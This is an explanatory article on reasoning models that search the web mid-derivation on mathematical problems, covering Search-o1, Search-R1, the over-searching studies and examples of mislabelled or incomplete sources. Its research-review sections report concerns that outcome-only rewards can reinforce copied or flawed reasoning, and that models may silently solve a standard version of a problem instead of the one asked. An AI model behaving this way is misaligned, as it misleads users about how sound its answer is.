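# Web search during AI reasoning on mathematical problems, and how retrieved sources lead to wrong answers

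## What it means to search the web in the middle of reasoning

Search during reasoning means that a language model searches the web while it is still working out an answer, so the results can change its later steps. It came into wide use in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that could search while reasoning. On a mathematical problem, a search can bring in a theorem, a table of values or a research paper that the model lacks. It can also bring in a formula with a condition missing, or a correct formula under the wrong name, and the model may then build on it when it could have derived the result itself.

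A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure makes the approaches that scored well more likely.

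These workings can be very long. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. It reports that the smaller one wrote an average of over 20,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American high-school math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Longer workings also improve accuracy. Without any tools, the larger model solved 50.4% of the 2025 AIME problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest.

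An unaided model answers without search, code or any other tool, using only the problem statement and what it learned in training. A model can get more information through a tool call, which is a request it writes during its reasoning. Outside software carries out the request and returns the result as text.

### One search, step by step

The commercial models hide most of this machinery, but for the gpt-oss models OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout of the text in *OpenAI Harmony Response Format*. One search runs like this:

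1. Before the question, a system message lists the tools available. The browser has three actions: search for a query, open a page, and find a phrase on a page.
2. The model begins its chain of thought. At some point it writes a message addressed to the search function instead of the user, with a query inside.
3. It closes that message with a special marker. The surrounding software recognises the marker and stops the model from generating any more text.
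4. The software runs the query and adds the results (ten, unless the model asks for another number) as a new message that carries the tool's name.
5. The software passes the whole text back to the model: instructions, question, chain of thought so far, query and results. The model continues from the end of it.

During a tool call, the software keeps the chain of thought (step 5) because the model needs it to continue reasoning. Once the model has given its final answer, the software normally drops the chain of thought before the next question.

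A retrieved source is the page, extract or summary that a search adds to the model's reasoning. It joins the same sequence of tokens as the model's own algebra, and everything the model writes afterwards can depend on both. When instructions conflict, the format gives the system message the highest priority and tool output the lowest. But this ranking doesn't help the model decide whether to believe a false formula on a web page, because a formula is not an instruction.

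The cycle can then repeat. The model might open one of the pages, try a better query, run some code, or answer without looking further.

### Searching first and searching midway

In retrieval-augmented generation, an older arrangement, software searches once based on the question and gives the results to the model, which then answers. OpenAI still offers something similar. According to its web search guide for developers, models on the older Chat Completions interface always search the web before responding, while models on the newer interface can choose whether to search. According to an earlier version of the guide, a non-reasoning model passes the user's query to the search tool without planning, while a reasoning model searches within its chain of thought, analyses the results and decides whether to keep searching.

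Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search-o1* that a single early search falls short because different steps of a hard problem call for different knowledge. In mathematics, the wording of a problem often gives no hint of the theorem that solves it. For example, Ernest Davis (2025), in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, asks whether a pentagon with sides 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3 always fits inside an ellipse with axes 10 and 5. A short proof uses a theorem of Cauchy's that the average width of a convex figure is at most its perimeter divided by π. A search on the problem as stated would probably turn up pages about pentagons and ellipses, but a model that has already reduced the problem to bounding a width can search for a theorem about widths.

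The timing of a search also changes how a bad source can affect the answer. If the model searches before deriving anything, the source influences the attempt from the start. If it searches midway, it already has a partial or perhaps even finished derivation, and the source may fill a gap, confirm a result, or contradict the derivation. When they conflict, the model has to choose between them.

### The April 2025 release

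*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, April 16, 2025) announced the company's first reasoning models able to use and combine every tool in ChatGPT, including web search and Python. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach them when to use a tool as well as how. In its example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with the previous year's. The model could search for utility data, search again if the first results fell short, write Python code to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result.

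In the system card, the safety document released with the models, OpenAI (2025) wrote that they "use tools in their chains of thought". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) saw that phrase as the important news. Models could already use tools, but using them within the chain of thought appeared to bring very significant improvements. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT but kept the approach. Its current guide recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for questions that need several sources, since it can refine its searches as it reads.

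In the announcement, OpenAI reported 2025 AIME scores of 99.5% for o4-mini and 98.4% for o3. Both models had access to Python, and OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools. The scores therefore show how well the models do with code, and we can learn little from them about search.

Other published figures combine the effects of web search and running code. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a browser and Python in the same phase, and it reports their results only as "no tools" and "with tools". On the 2025 AIME, tools raised the larger model's score from 50.4% to 72.9% at the lowest reasoning setting and from 92.5% to 97.9% at the highest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, its score at the highest setting rose from 14.9% to 19.0%. The AIME figures don't separate the effects of the two tools, but Python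 probably accounts for most of the gain, because competition problems with whole-number answers are much better suited to calculation than to web search. Either tool could have helped on Humanity's Last Exam.

Web search and Python fail in different ways. Python's output follows from the code the model wrote, so an error in the output is usually an error in the code. A proof assistant such as Lean is stricter still, because it is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. A web page has no such check and was written for some other purpose, so the model has to judge whether it is right and whether it fits the problem.

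A model may not search even when search is switched on. Davis, who ran o4-mini with the search option on and off, found that OpenAI had published almost nothing about when the option led to a search or how the model used the results.

### Four kinds of mathematical problem

What a search could add depends on what information the problem leaves out. Roughly, some mathematical problems are self-contained, some need a known theorem, some need tabulated data, and some are research questions that depend on the literature.

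A self-contained problem includes all the information a competent solver needs. In one of Davis's problems, the task is to find the remainder when 13, raised to the power 11⁴⁶²⁸, is divided by 37. By Fermat's little theorem, which any current model can state without searching, 13³⁶ leaves remainder 1, so only the exponent's remainder on division by 36 matters. Since 11⁶ leaves remainder 1 on division by 36, and 4628 = 6 × 771 + 2, the exponent leaves the same remainder as 11² = 121, which is 13. The answer is therefore the remainder when 13¹³ is divided by 37, which is 19. A search could add only someone else's working. Over-searching means calling search when it cannot improve the answer.

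Other problems require a known theorem that the solver could not reasonably rediscover. Davis gives a logic puzzle about invented classes of numbers, and one way to solve it relies on there being infinitely many primes in the sequence 81, 241, 401, ..., which rises by 160 each time. Dirichlet proved in 1837 that such a sequence contains infinitely many primes whenever the starting number and the step have no common factor. Davis says that no student could derive the proof during a test.

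Large models have probably memorised Dirichlet's theorem, and every version Davis tried solved the puzzle, including the one with search off. Obscure results are harder to recall. The research group Epoch AI gathered mathematicians' comments on the chains of thought of o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Around 75% of those chains contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. One mathematician noticed that the model would recall a formula's name but fail to reproduce the formula, which a model with search could look up by name. Another thought that letting such a system browse for relevant results would help a good deal.

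Another way to solve the same puzzle requires finding a Mersenne prime, a prime p of the form 2ᵏ − 1, for which 6ᵖ is larger than the factorial of 40,320. The prime 2¹⁷ − 1 is too small, but the next Mersenne prime, 2¹⁹ − 1, is large enough. A solver can find it in a published list, and Davis considered this the only place in the twenty problems where searching had obvious value. But a few lines of code could also test whether 2¹⁹ − 1 is prime, which is another reason it is hard to credit a gain to search when both tools are on.

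Answering a research question can include finding out whether the literature already answers it. Thomas Bloom's online index of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 685 of 1,105 as open on October 31, 2025. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report published solutions to ten problems that the index had not marked as solved, and notable partial progress on ten more. Mathematicians had been working on questions that had already been answered. A model without search might prove such a result again, but it could not tell from the problem statement alone that someone had already proved it.

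The same property makes research questions hard to use as tests. *PACE* (2026) describes an AI system for proving research results, tested with no web access, with a frozen collection of earlier abstracts, and with the live web. Scores rose at each step on all three measures; on one, they went from 35.29 to 39.22 and then to 56.86. But the live web could include the published solutions. Search-time contamination occurs when a search during a test returns the test's own questions or answers, and because of it the large second increase may overstate how much the system's mathematics improved.

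### When a source replaces a derivation

The central question is when a retrieved source leads the model to replace a correct derivation with a wrong answer. Answering it for a particular problem requires the model's results both with and without search. In a right-to-wrong change, the model solves the problem without search but misses it with search; a wrong-to-right change is the reverse. Overall accuracy can hide right-to-wrong changes because it shows only the net effect. If search corrects eight answers in a hundred and makes three correct answers wrong, accuracy rises by five points despite the three new errors.

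A source can be mislabelled or incomplete. A mislabelled source attaches its content to the wrong name, number, definition or status. For example, a page headed "Mersenne primes" might list 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, which are values of the exponent k rather than the primes 2ᵏ − 1. An incomplete source lacks a condition, case or formula that the problem needs. For example, a page might say that Dirichlet's theorem guarantees infinitely many primes in a sequence with a constant difference, but omit the condition that the first term and the difference have no common factor greater than 1. Without that condition the theorem is false, since the sequence 4, 10, 16, 22, … contains no primes. A correct source can also lead to a wrong answer if the model misreads it or applies it to the wrong problem.

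Davis's printed solution to the remainder problem incorrectly gives 1 as the remainder when 13¹⁸ is divided by 37. The remainder is actually 36. The solution's final answer of 19 is still correct because the error cancels for that particular exponent. But if a model searched while trying to find the remainder of 13²⁰ and relied on the incorrect remainder, it would reduce 13²⁰ to 13² and answer 21, whereas multiplying the powers out gives 16.

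## How a model decides to search and what it does with the results

A source can affect a derivation only after the model has searched and some of the source's content has entered the chain of thought. Commercial systems keep most of this process private, but the prompts, code and some sample outputs are public for Search-o1, which Li and colleagues released in January 2025. We can therefore follow a query from when the model writes it to the step that uses the result.

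### From query to result in Search-o1

Search-o1 adds web search to an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, without further training. Under the prompt's instructions, the model can search by writing a query between two special markers, can repeat this up to a fixed limit, and should continue reasoning once it has what it needs. A search runs only when the model writes a query this way, and no separate program measures how confident the model is. The model generates the query like any other text, based on everything that comes before it.

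Li and colleagues intended the model to search when it lacked knowledge, and they used hedging words as a rough sign of such gaps. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the model wrote "perhaps" about 30 times per answer without search and about 16 times with Search-o1. The search results probably resolved some of the uncertainty, but a wrong formula could also reduce hedging.

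Once the model closes its query, the software pauses it, sends the query to Bing and takes the top ten results. A page-reading service then fetches the text of the pages. Next, Search-o1 runs the same model a second time, separately, in a step that Li and colleagues call Reason-in-Documents. In this second run, the model receives the reasoning so far, the query and the pages. It writes an analysis of the pages, then a short passage of useful information. The software copies only the short passage into the original chain of thought, not the full text of the pages. If the pages don't help, the model writes only that in the passage.

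Li and colleagues give two reasons for not inserting whole pages. Web pages are long and mostly irrelevant to the current step, so they can interrupt the reasoning and add noise to it. Reasoning models may also process long documents poorly, because their specialised training has weakened some of their general abilities.

But the main run never receives the original pages, so if the second run leaves out a theorem's condition when condensing them, the main run can't detect the omission. The prompt includes an instruction to make sure the information is accurate, but nothing for the second run to check the pages against.

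The second run can also add claims that were on none of the retrieved pages. In one published example, the model was asked how many carbon atoms remain after three chemical reactions, and it searched only for how the first type of reaction works. The condensed result explained this but also included the conclusion that the final product has 10 carbon atoms. The correct number is 11, because the last reaction adds one. The second run had received the earlier reasoning and apparently continued it, so a wrong answer to the whole question entered the chain of thought as a search result. The model then worked through the remaining reactions itself and answered 11.

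### A search on a competition problem

Li and colleagues also published an example from the 2023 AMC, an American school mathematics competition. The problem writes tan 2023x as a fraction whose top and bottom are polynomials in tan x, with the bottom starting at 1, and asks for the coefficient of tan²⁰²³x on the top. The model was unsure whether a general formula existed, vaguely recalled something about Bernoulli polynomials, and searched for "tangent multiple angle formula". The condensed result gave a correct formula that gets each multiple from the one before:

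tan nx = (tan (n−1)x + tan x) / (1 − tan (n−1)x · tan x)

It also described this formula as particularly useful for large n, such as 2023. The model rejected this claim because it would have to apply the formula about two thousand times. Instead, it looked at n = 1, 3 and 5, where the coefficients are 1, −1 and 1, assumed that the signs keep alternating, and correctly answered −1.

The model had given up on the formula too soon. If tan nx is written as Nₙ/Dₙ and tan x as t, the formula gives Nₙ = Nₙ₋₁ + tDₙ₋₁ and Dₙ = Dₙ₋₁ − tNₙ₋₁. For odd n, the highest power in Nₙ comes from tDₙ₋₁, and the highest power in Dₙ₋₁ comes from −tNₙ₋₂. So the coefficient changes sign every time n rises by 2, which proves the pattern the model had only guessed. The search had returned a correct and sufficient source, and an accuracy score would count this as a success for search, but the model got its answer by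 extrapolating from three cases.

### The mathematics scores from early 2025

Li and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, 40 from the 2023 AMC and 30 from the 2024 AIME. They compared four setups: answering without search, receiving ten documents found with the original question, searching during reasoning and opening full pages on demand, and using Search-o1, which condenses the search results.

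| Arrangement | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 83.2% | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| One search before reasoning | 84.8% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Search during reasoning, with full pages | 85.0% | 85.0% | 56.7% |
| Search-o1 | 86.4% | 85.0% | 56.7% |

These gains are small. Compared with no search, Search-o1 solved 16 more problems on MATH500 and one more on each of the other two sets. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Condensing the pages made a difference of seven problems on MATH500 and none on the other two sets, so the mathematics results give little support to the claim that raw pages are disruptive. The coding results support it better. On a set of programming problems, the model scored 26.8% with full pages and 33.0% with condensed results, the same as without search.

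Li and colleagues' scoring method makes search look safer than it was. If a run with retrieval ended without a final answer, they substituted the answer the same model gave without search. A bad search result that misled the model until it ran out of space would therefore not necessarily lower the score.

In the version published in November 2025, Li and colleagues added two more base models. On the AIME, Search-o1 raised the weaker one, Sky-T1-32B-Preview, from 43.3% to 50.0%. The stronger one, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 73.3% both without search and with Search-o1, and 70.0% when it searched without the condensing step. These results fit the idea that search mostly makes up for gaps in what a model knows or can derive, although two models are far too few to establish a trend. Models have also improved a lot since then, and the larger gpt-oss model scores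 so high on the AIME without tools that search can add little on problems of this kind.

Results for Qwen2.5-32B, a model without reasoning training, suggest that deciding when to search is a separate skill. The model scored 75.8% on MATH500 without search, 82.6% when given ten documents at the start, and 74.8% when it chose its own searches. On the AIME, it scored 23.3%, 30.0% and 20.0% respectively. Some of the benefit of the documents may have come from pages that already contained solutions, since competition problems are widely posted online.

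### Learning when to search

Search-o1 relies on a prompt, and Li and colleagues left training to future work. Other researchers soon used reinforcement learning to teach models to search. A widely studied example is Search-R1, which *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes and builds on. During training, the model answers a question by writing its reasoning, queries and final answer in separately marked blocks, and the software inserts search results after each query. The whole attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

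A model learns when to search from the results of its training attempts, without labels marking the right moment. If attempts that look up a fact tend to succeed where attempts that guess it fail, the model gradually searches more in similar situations. This works well when the facts are hard to remember and the reference answers are reliable.

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't measure whether the steps were good. The model isn't penalized for a needless search if its answer is right, and it gets no reward for a good search if it makes a mistake in the last line. An attempt that relies on a false statement also gets the full reward if the error happens to cancel out, as it does in Davis's printed solution to the remainder problem. A model that copied that solution from a web page would get the same reward as one that derived every step correctly, and training would make the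 copying a little more likely.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how well another model used search to answer factual questions. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, the judge found that the reasoning after a search result was based on that result in 68.5% of cases on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and 56.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. On Natural Questions, the judge also found that 93.5% of queries followed sensibly from the reasoning before them. So the model usually had a reason to search, but it often made poor use of the results.

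Accuracy scores can almost completely hide a model's poor use of search results. Another version of Search-R1, which was also rewarded for correct formatting, answered 48.8% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 48.0% for the original. But the judge approved only 24.1% of the steps it took after a search result. When Xu and colleagues read its outputs, they found that it often went from one result to the next query without discussing the documents, and kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

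They then trained a model with a small additional reward, introduced after training had begun, for basing its reasoning on the results. Its average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and its average score for using the results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. When the reward applied from the start instead, the model used the results even more faithfully, but its accuracy was only 43.3%.

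It isn't clear that this would help with mathematics. The extra reward encourages a model to follow its sources, which is useful when the source is Wikipedia and the question is factual. But if a page states a theorem without a necessary condition, reasoning that follows the page closely will be wrong, and the judge would still approve it. A mathematical reward would need to check whether the statement is true and applies to the problem.

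### Searching without need

In mathematics, over-searching is easiest to recognise on self-contained problems. But the available measurements come from factual questions, where a search is needless if the model can already answer without it or if nobody can know the answer.

Wu and colleagues measured how often models search for something they could have answered without searching. They took two 7-billion-parameter models trained to search, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, and split the models' attempts at questions from four datasets into steps. For each step with a search, they asked the model to answer the query from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 answered correctly in 27.7% of its search steps, and R1-Searcher in 20.2%. These searches were avoidable but not necessarily harmful, since many probably returned the same fact the model would have given.

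Of the steps in which the models didn't search, 34% of Search-R1's and 63% of R1-Searcher's contained errors. So the same models that searched for information they already had also relied on memory when it was wrong. Telling them to search less would have reduced the unnecessary searches but probably led to more of these errors.

Wu and colleagues compared attempts at the same questions, measuring the model's confidence in its queries by the probability of the least probable word or part of a word. Attempts with more confident queries were usually somewhat more accurate. They then trained a smaller model with a reward that required both a correct answer and confident queries. Its rate of avoidable searches fell only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9%, but its error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%.

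In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (January 2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues studied what happens when a model should not answer a question. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The rest were about something unknown, relied on a false assumption, or left out necessary information. For example, "Georgia" in "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state. A model got credit on the unanswerable questions if it declined to answer or pointed out the problem.

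Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of appropriate responses on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The worst results were on questions with missing information, where the average fell to 22.0%.

Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of search rounds for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. The first search improved its accuracy on answerable questions the most. Accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, while its responses to unanswerable questions kept getting worse. The number of tokens used per correct response rose throughout, with each token the model wrote counted as one, each token it read as a quarter, and each search as 500. Between o4-mini's lowest and highest reasoning settings, this number almost tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy fell from 60.4%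 to 60.0%.

The retrieved documents may explain part of this. People write many more pages about what they know than about what they don't, so a search on an unanswerable question usually returns something that looks like an answer. The models declined to answer only 16–20% of the time when all the retrieved evidence appeared to support an answer, compared with 89–99% when all of it indicated that the question had no answer. These were different questions, and some were probably easier to recognise as unanswerable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models were relying on the documents to decide whether to answer.

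Mathematical problems can be unanswerable in similar ways, for example by omitting a condition or asking for a proof of something false. A search for such a problem could well return a page about the standard version, with the missing condition included, and the model might then solve that version without mentioning the change. Neither study tested this, so the size of the effect in mathematics is unknown. Both studies tested how models use facts, with questions whose answers a model could rarely derive, whereas a model can solve some mathematical problems without searching.

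### Searching to confirm a guess

A model may also have a good reason to search but look only for evidence that supports an answer it already has in mind. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this in search agents, which are models that work through a task by making repeated tool calls. The questions are not about mathematics. Most of the analysis uses BrowseComp, a set of factual questions designed to require long web searches, and a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents.

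Many of these questions did not need a search. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. For every model, the main idea in more than half of the search queries first appeared in text the model itself had written, and in later rounds the share exceeded 60%. When a search returned a document that supported the correct answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

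One test removed all the documents that supported the correct answers and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. The average score across six models fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with these documents, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Scores should have stayed close to those without tools if the models had fallen back on their own best answers when they found nothing useful. After searching, the models evidently failed to give correct answers that they could produce without tools. The scores don't show how often they switched to a wrong answer and how often they gave up, but either would be a right-to-wrong change.

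To test searching without the help of remembered answers, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points lower than their BrowseComp scores. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so remembered answers had probably inflated the models' BrowseComp scores.

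In mathematics, a query based on the model's own idea is often a good one. In Davis's pentagon problem, for example, it would be good to search for theorems about widths. The danger is greater when the idea is a half-remembered formula, like those Epoch AI's mathematicians noticed in o3-mini-high's reasoning. If the query contains a wrong name or formula, the search is more likely to return pages about the wrong thing or pages that repeat the mistake.

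### Stopping before it has all the facts

The clearest mathematical evidence about incomplete searching comes from very easy problems. *GSM-AGENT* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that current models solve almost perfectly. It separates each problem into its question and its premises, the facts needed to answer it. It uses a language model to turn each premise into a realistic document, such as a receipt, a chat message or a diary entry, and puts all the documents into one searchable database. The tested model sees only the question and has to find the facts.

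For example, a problem might state that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and ask how many she sold altogether. The answer is 48 + 24 = 72. In this test, the model would see only "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether?" One document would contain the April figure of 48, and another would include the fact that she sold half as many in May. A model that found only the first document and stopped searching might answer 48.

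The full database has 32,315 documents for 7,323 problems, or about 4.4 per problem. Each search returns five documents, and the model can ask for further pages of results. The researchers removed the names from the text of 30% of the documents to prevent the model from just searching for a name, though it could still see who a document was about after retrieving it. They also added dates so that two problems about people called Alice wouldn't get mixed up. They discarded any problem that Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't solve when given all of that problem's documents.

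This design keeps the arithmetic the same and changes only whether the model has to gather the facts. GPT-5 scored 66.78%, about 33 percentage points lower than when the prompt contained everything it needed. OpenAI's o3 scored 68.46%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.33%, and GPT-4o 22.67%. The sample had 100 problems, which most models attempted three times. Of these, 88 were solved by at least one model, so some of the other 12 may have been impossible or badly worded. Even if all 12 were, GPT-5 would still have missed about a fifth of the problems because of how it searched or used the results.

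The loss came mainly from missing information. GPT-5 found all the relevant documents for only 52% of the problems, and o3 for 53%. GPT-5's accuracy was higher than 52%, so it must have answered at least 15% of the problems correctly without finding every document. It may have guessed a missing number or worked it out from something else, so this is another case where a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

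Weaker models mostly stopped searching far too soon. GPT-5 made about ten tool calls per problem and o3 about thirteen, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made three and DeepSeek-V3 made fewer than one on average. Zhu and colleagues told several models to continue whenever they tried to stop, but this didn't reliably improve accuracy. Kimi K2 went from about 5 calls to 25, but its accuracy rose only from 37.4% to 40.0%. Llama 4 Scout improved from 12.5% to 25.5%, while Llama 4 Maverick fell from 20.0% to 13.0%.

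To find out what the better models did differently, the researchers grouped the documents into 250 topics and matched each query to the nearest one. This showed whether a model was trying a new topic, staying on the same one, or returning to one it had left. Models that returned to earlier topics more often were more accurate. These returns made up about 25% of o3's calls and 17% of GPT-5's, but less than 1% of GPT-4o's.

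One of o3's attempts shows why this helps. The question was how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990, and it didn't mention what they had bought. On its third search, o3 looked for a payment "ledger" among the financial records and found nothing useful. Two searches later, it tried simpler wording on the same topic and found a record of Becky's discount. Much later, a search for a coupon turned up Kelly's discount and an order slip for apples. Only then could o3 search for apple prices, and it found the last of the six documents on its 35th search. The third search had failed because of its wording, and a model that concluded the document didn't exist would have missed Becky's discount.

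The link between returning to topics and accuracy may not be causal, since stronger models may do both. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding a tool that encouraged models to revisit earlier searches. Qwen3-235B improved from 19.3% to 45.7% and Kimi K2 from 37.4% to 45.6%. But Kimi K2 did just as well, at 46.0%, when instructed to think more, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell to 11.1% with the revisiting tool. When the researchers cut the database to a quarter of its size, o3's accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, though the arithmetic was unchanged.

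The documents in this test are all meant to be accurate, and each gives a single fact. Searching for a theorem is harder in one respect, because a page that states it without its conditions can look complete. In the Natalia problem, the model has to find a total, so a careful model has some reason to look for more sales. But if a page states Dirichlet's theorem without the common-factor condition, the statement contains no sign that anything is missing.

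## Mathematical sources that are mislabelled or incomplete

A page about mathematics can lead a model to a wrong answer even if almost everything on it is true. It can have any of five faults:

- A name or symbol has several meanings, and the page uses a different one from the problem.
- A table has a wrong entry, or a correct entry under the wrong label.
- A theorem lacks one of its conditions.
- A formula disappeared or changed when software turned the page into plain text.
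- A recorded status is out of date, for example because a list still calls a solved problem open.

Clashing conventions, wrong table entries and outdated statuses make a source mislabelled, while missing conditions and lost formulas make it incomplete. Models also misquote sound papers, and some tests have wrong answer keys, but those errors are not in the source.

Damaged formulas are easy to overlook because the damage happens before the model reads the page. Search tools usually give a model plain text, and a careless conversion drops the superscript formatting from exponents. In Davis's remainder problem, for example, the task is to find the remainder when 13 to the power 11⁴⁶²⁸ is divided by 37. If a page lost that formatting, the exponent would become 114628, which looks like an ordinary number, and the remainder would be 34 instead of 19. A formula displayed as an image may vanish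 altogether, but this tends to leave a visible gap in the sentence.

The next three examples, about symmetry groups, knots and primes, illustrate how the other faults can produce wrong answers. None of them is a recorded failure of a model.

### One name for two groups

A regular polygon with n sides has n rotations, counting the one that leaves everything in place, and n reflections. These 2n symmetries form a dihedral group. Some textbooks write it as Dₙ, after the number of sides, and others as D₂ₙ, after the number of symmetries. "D8" can therefore mean the symmetry group of an octagon, which has 16 symmetries, or that of a square, which has 8.

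Suppose a problem asks how many subgroups the dihedral group D8 has. A subgroup is a nonempty set of the group's symmetries that contains the result of combining or undoing any of its members. The dihedral group with 2n elements has τ(n) + σ(n) subgroups, where τ(n) is the number of divisors of n and σ(n) is the sum of those divisors.

We can derive this formula by counting the subgroups without reflections and those with reflections separately. For each divisor m of n, exactly one subgroup consists of only m rotations, which gives τ(n) subgroups without reflections. Any other subgroup has equal numbers of rotations and reflections. If it has m of each, m determines the rotations, and the n reflections split into n/m sets of m, each of which forms a subgroup with those rotations. There are therefore n/m such subgroups. Summing n/m over all the divisors m gives σ(n), because n/m also runs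 through the divisors of n.

For the square, n is 4, which has 3 divisors (1, 2 and 4) that sum to 7, so there are 3 + 7 = 10 subgroups. For the octagon, n is 8, which has 4 divisors (1, 2, 4 and 8) that sum to 15, so there are 4 + 15 = 19 subgroups.

A search for "number of subgroups of D8" could return 10 or 19, and both would be correct, because some sources name the group after its number of elements and others after the polygon's number of sides. The formula τ(n) + σ(n) for the number of subgroups of Dₙ uses the second convention. If the problem uses the first, a model that puts n = 8 into the formula gets 19 when the answer is 10. Knowing the number of elements would show which group a page means, but a short extract may not include it.

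### A knot that the tables counted twice

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots are the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. Knot tables sort knots by the smallest number of crossings in any drawing and usually count a knot and its mirror image as one. The label 10₁₆₁ refers to the 161st knot in the list of those with ten crossings.

In 1973, Kenneth Perko noticed that two ten-crossing knots in Charles Little's 1900 table were the same knot. Dale Rolfsen's widely used 1976 table still listed both, as 10₁₆₁ and 10₁₆₂, so it had 166 ten-crossing knots when there are only 165.

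Each crossing in a drawing of a knot counts as +1 or −1 depending on how the strands pass, and the sum is the drawing's writhe. Little had also claimed, as a theorem, that all drawings of the same knot have the same writhe if they have no removable crossings. The two drawings in the Perko pair have different writhes, so the theorem implied that they were different knots. They are the same knot, so the theorem is false. Before 1973, anyone who checked the table against the theorem would have found that the two agreed.

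The correction then created a labelling problem. The editors of an online table, Knot Atlas' *Knot table*, removed 10₁₆₂ and renumbered the knots after it:

| Rolfsen's label | Knot Atlas label |
|---|---|
| 10₁₆₁ and 10₁₆₂ | 10₁₆₁ |
| 10₁₆₃ | 10₁₆₂ |
| 10₁₆₄ | 10₁₆₃ |
| 10₁₆₅ | 10₁₆₄ |
| 10₁₆₆ | 10₁₆₅ |

Four labels, 10₁₆₂ to 10₁₆₅, refer to different knots in Rolfsen's table and the Knot Atlas. If a problem about 10₁₆₄ used Rolfsen's numbering, a model that looked up that label in the Knot Atlas would find the properties of Rolfsen's 10₁₆₅. These would probably look reasonable because they are correct for a real ten-crossing knot.

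Because of this fault, the reference site MathWorld and the mathematician Richard Elwes's book *Mathematics 1001* both printed a picture of the wrong pair, as Elwes described in his post *The revenge of the Perko pair* (2013). They put 10₁₆₁ beside the renumbered 10₁₆₂ and presented two different knots as the same one. Perko pointed out the mistake and added, in a comment on the post, that a simple calculation of the writhe would have exposed it. Ignoring the sign, any ten-crossing drawing of the true pair has a writhe between 8 and 10, but the wrong drawing had a writhe of 3.

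MathWorld has since corrected its page, *Perko Pair*, where Weisstein explains the renumbering and warns that 10₁₆₁ and 10₁₆₂ in the Knot Atlas are distinct. According to another comment on the post, Weisstein's 1999 printed encyclopedia showed the right pair, so this reference seems to have been right, then wrong, then right again. A model could retrieve either version, depending on the date of the copy it finds.

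Elwes wrote that the latest editions of Rolfsen's book leave a gap where 10₁₆₂ used to be, but according to Weisstein, the 2003 printing keeps both drawings and adds a note under 10₁₆₂ that it is equivalent to 10₁₆₁. Weisstein is probably right, since a reader of Elwes's post also reported that every edition shows both.

### A theorem without its condition

Suppose a page quotes Dirichlet's theorem without the condition that the first term and the common difference share no factor greater than 1, and a problem asks how many primes have the form 6n + 3, where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Applying the incomplete theorem gives the answer "infinitely many". But every term of the sequence 3, 9, 15, 21, … is a multiple of 3, so 3 is the only prime in it and the correct answer is one.

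With a step of 6, the possible starting numbers are 0 to 5, and the theorem applies only to 1 and 5. Starting from 2 or 3 gives a single prime, and starting from 0 or 4 gives none. A model that tested the shortened theorem on 6n + 1 would find many primes and might take them as evidence for it.

A stronger version of the theorem also depends on the condition. In the long run, the primes divide evenly among the starting numbers that satisfy it, so about half of all primes have the form 6n + 1 and half have the form 6n + 5. Without the condition, the theorem would seem to imply that each of the six forms contains a sixth of the primes.

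A model can catch this mistake by writing out four terms of 6n + 3. But many conditions in research mathematics concern infinite objects or very large numbers, and a model can't test those by trying a few cases.

### Solved problems listed as open

A model that checks whether a problem is still open depends on the literature and on lists such as Thomas Bloom's index of Erdős problems.

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke explain that "open" on this index means, in practice, that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. That search may have been poor. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students, then eventually found a solution in a 1976 paper. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", does not identify which problem it solves.

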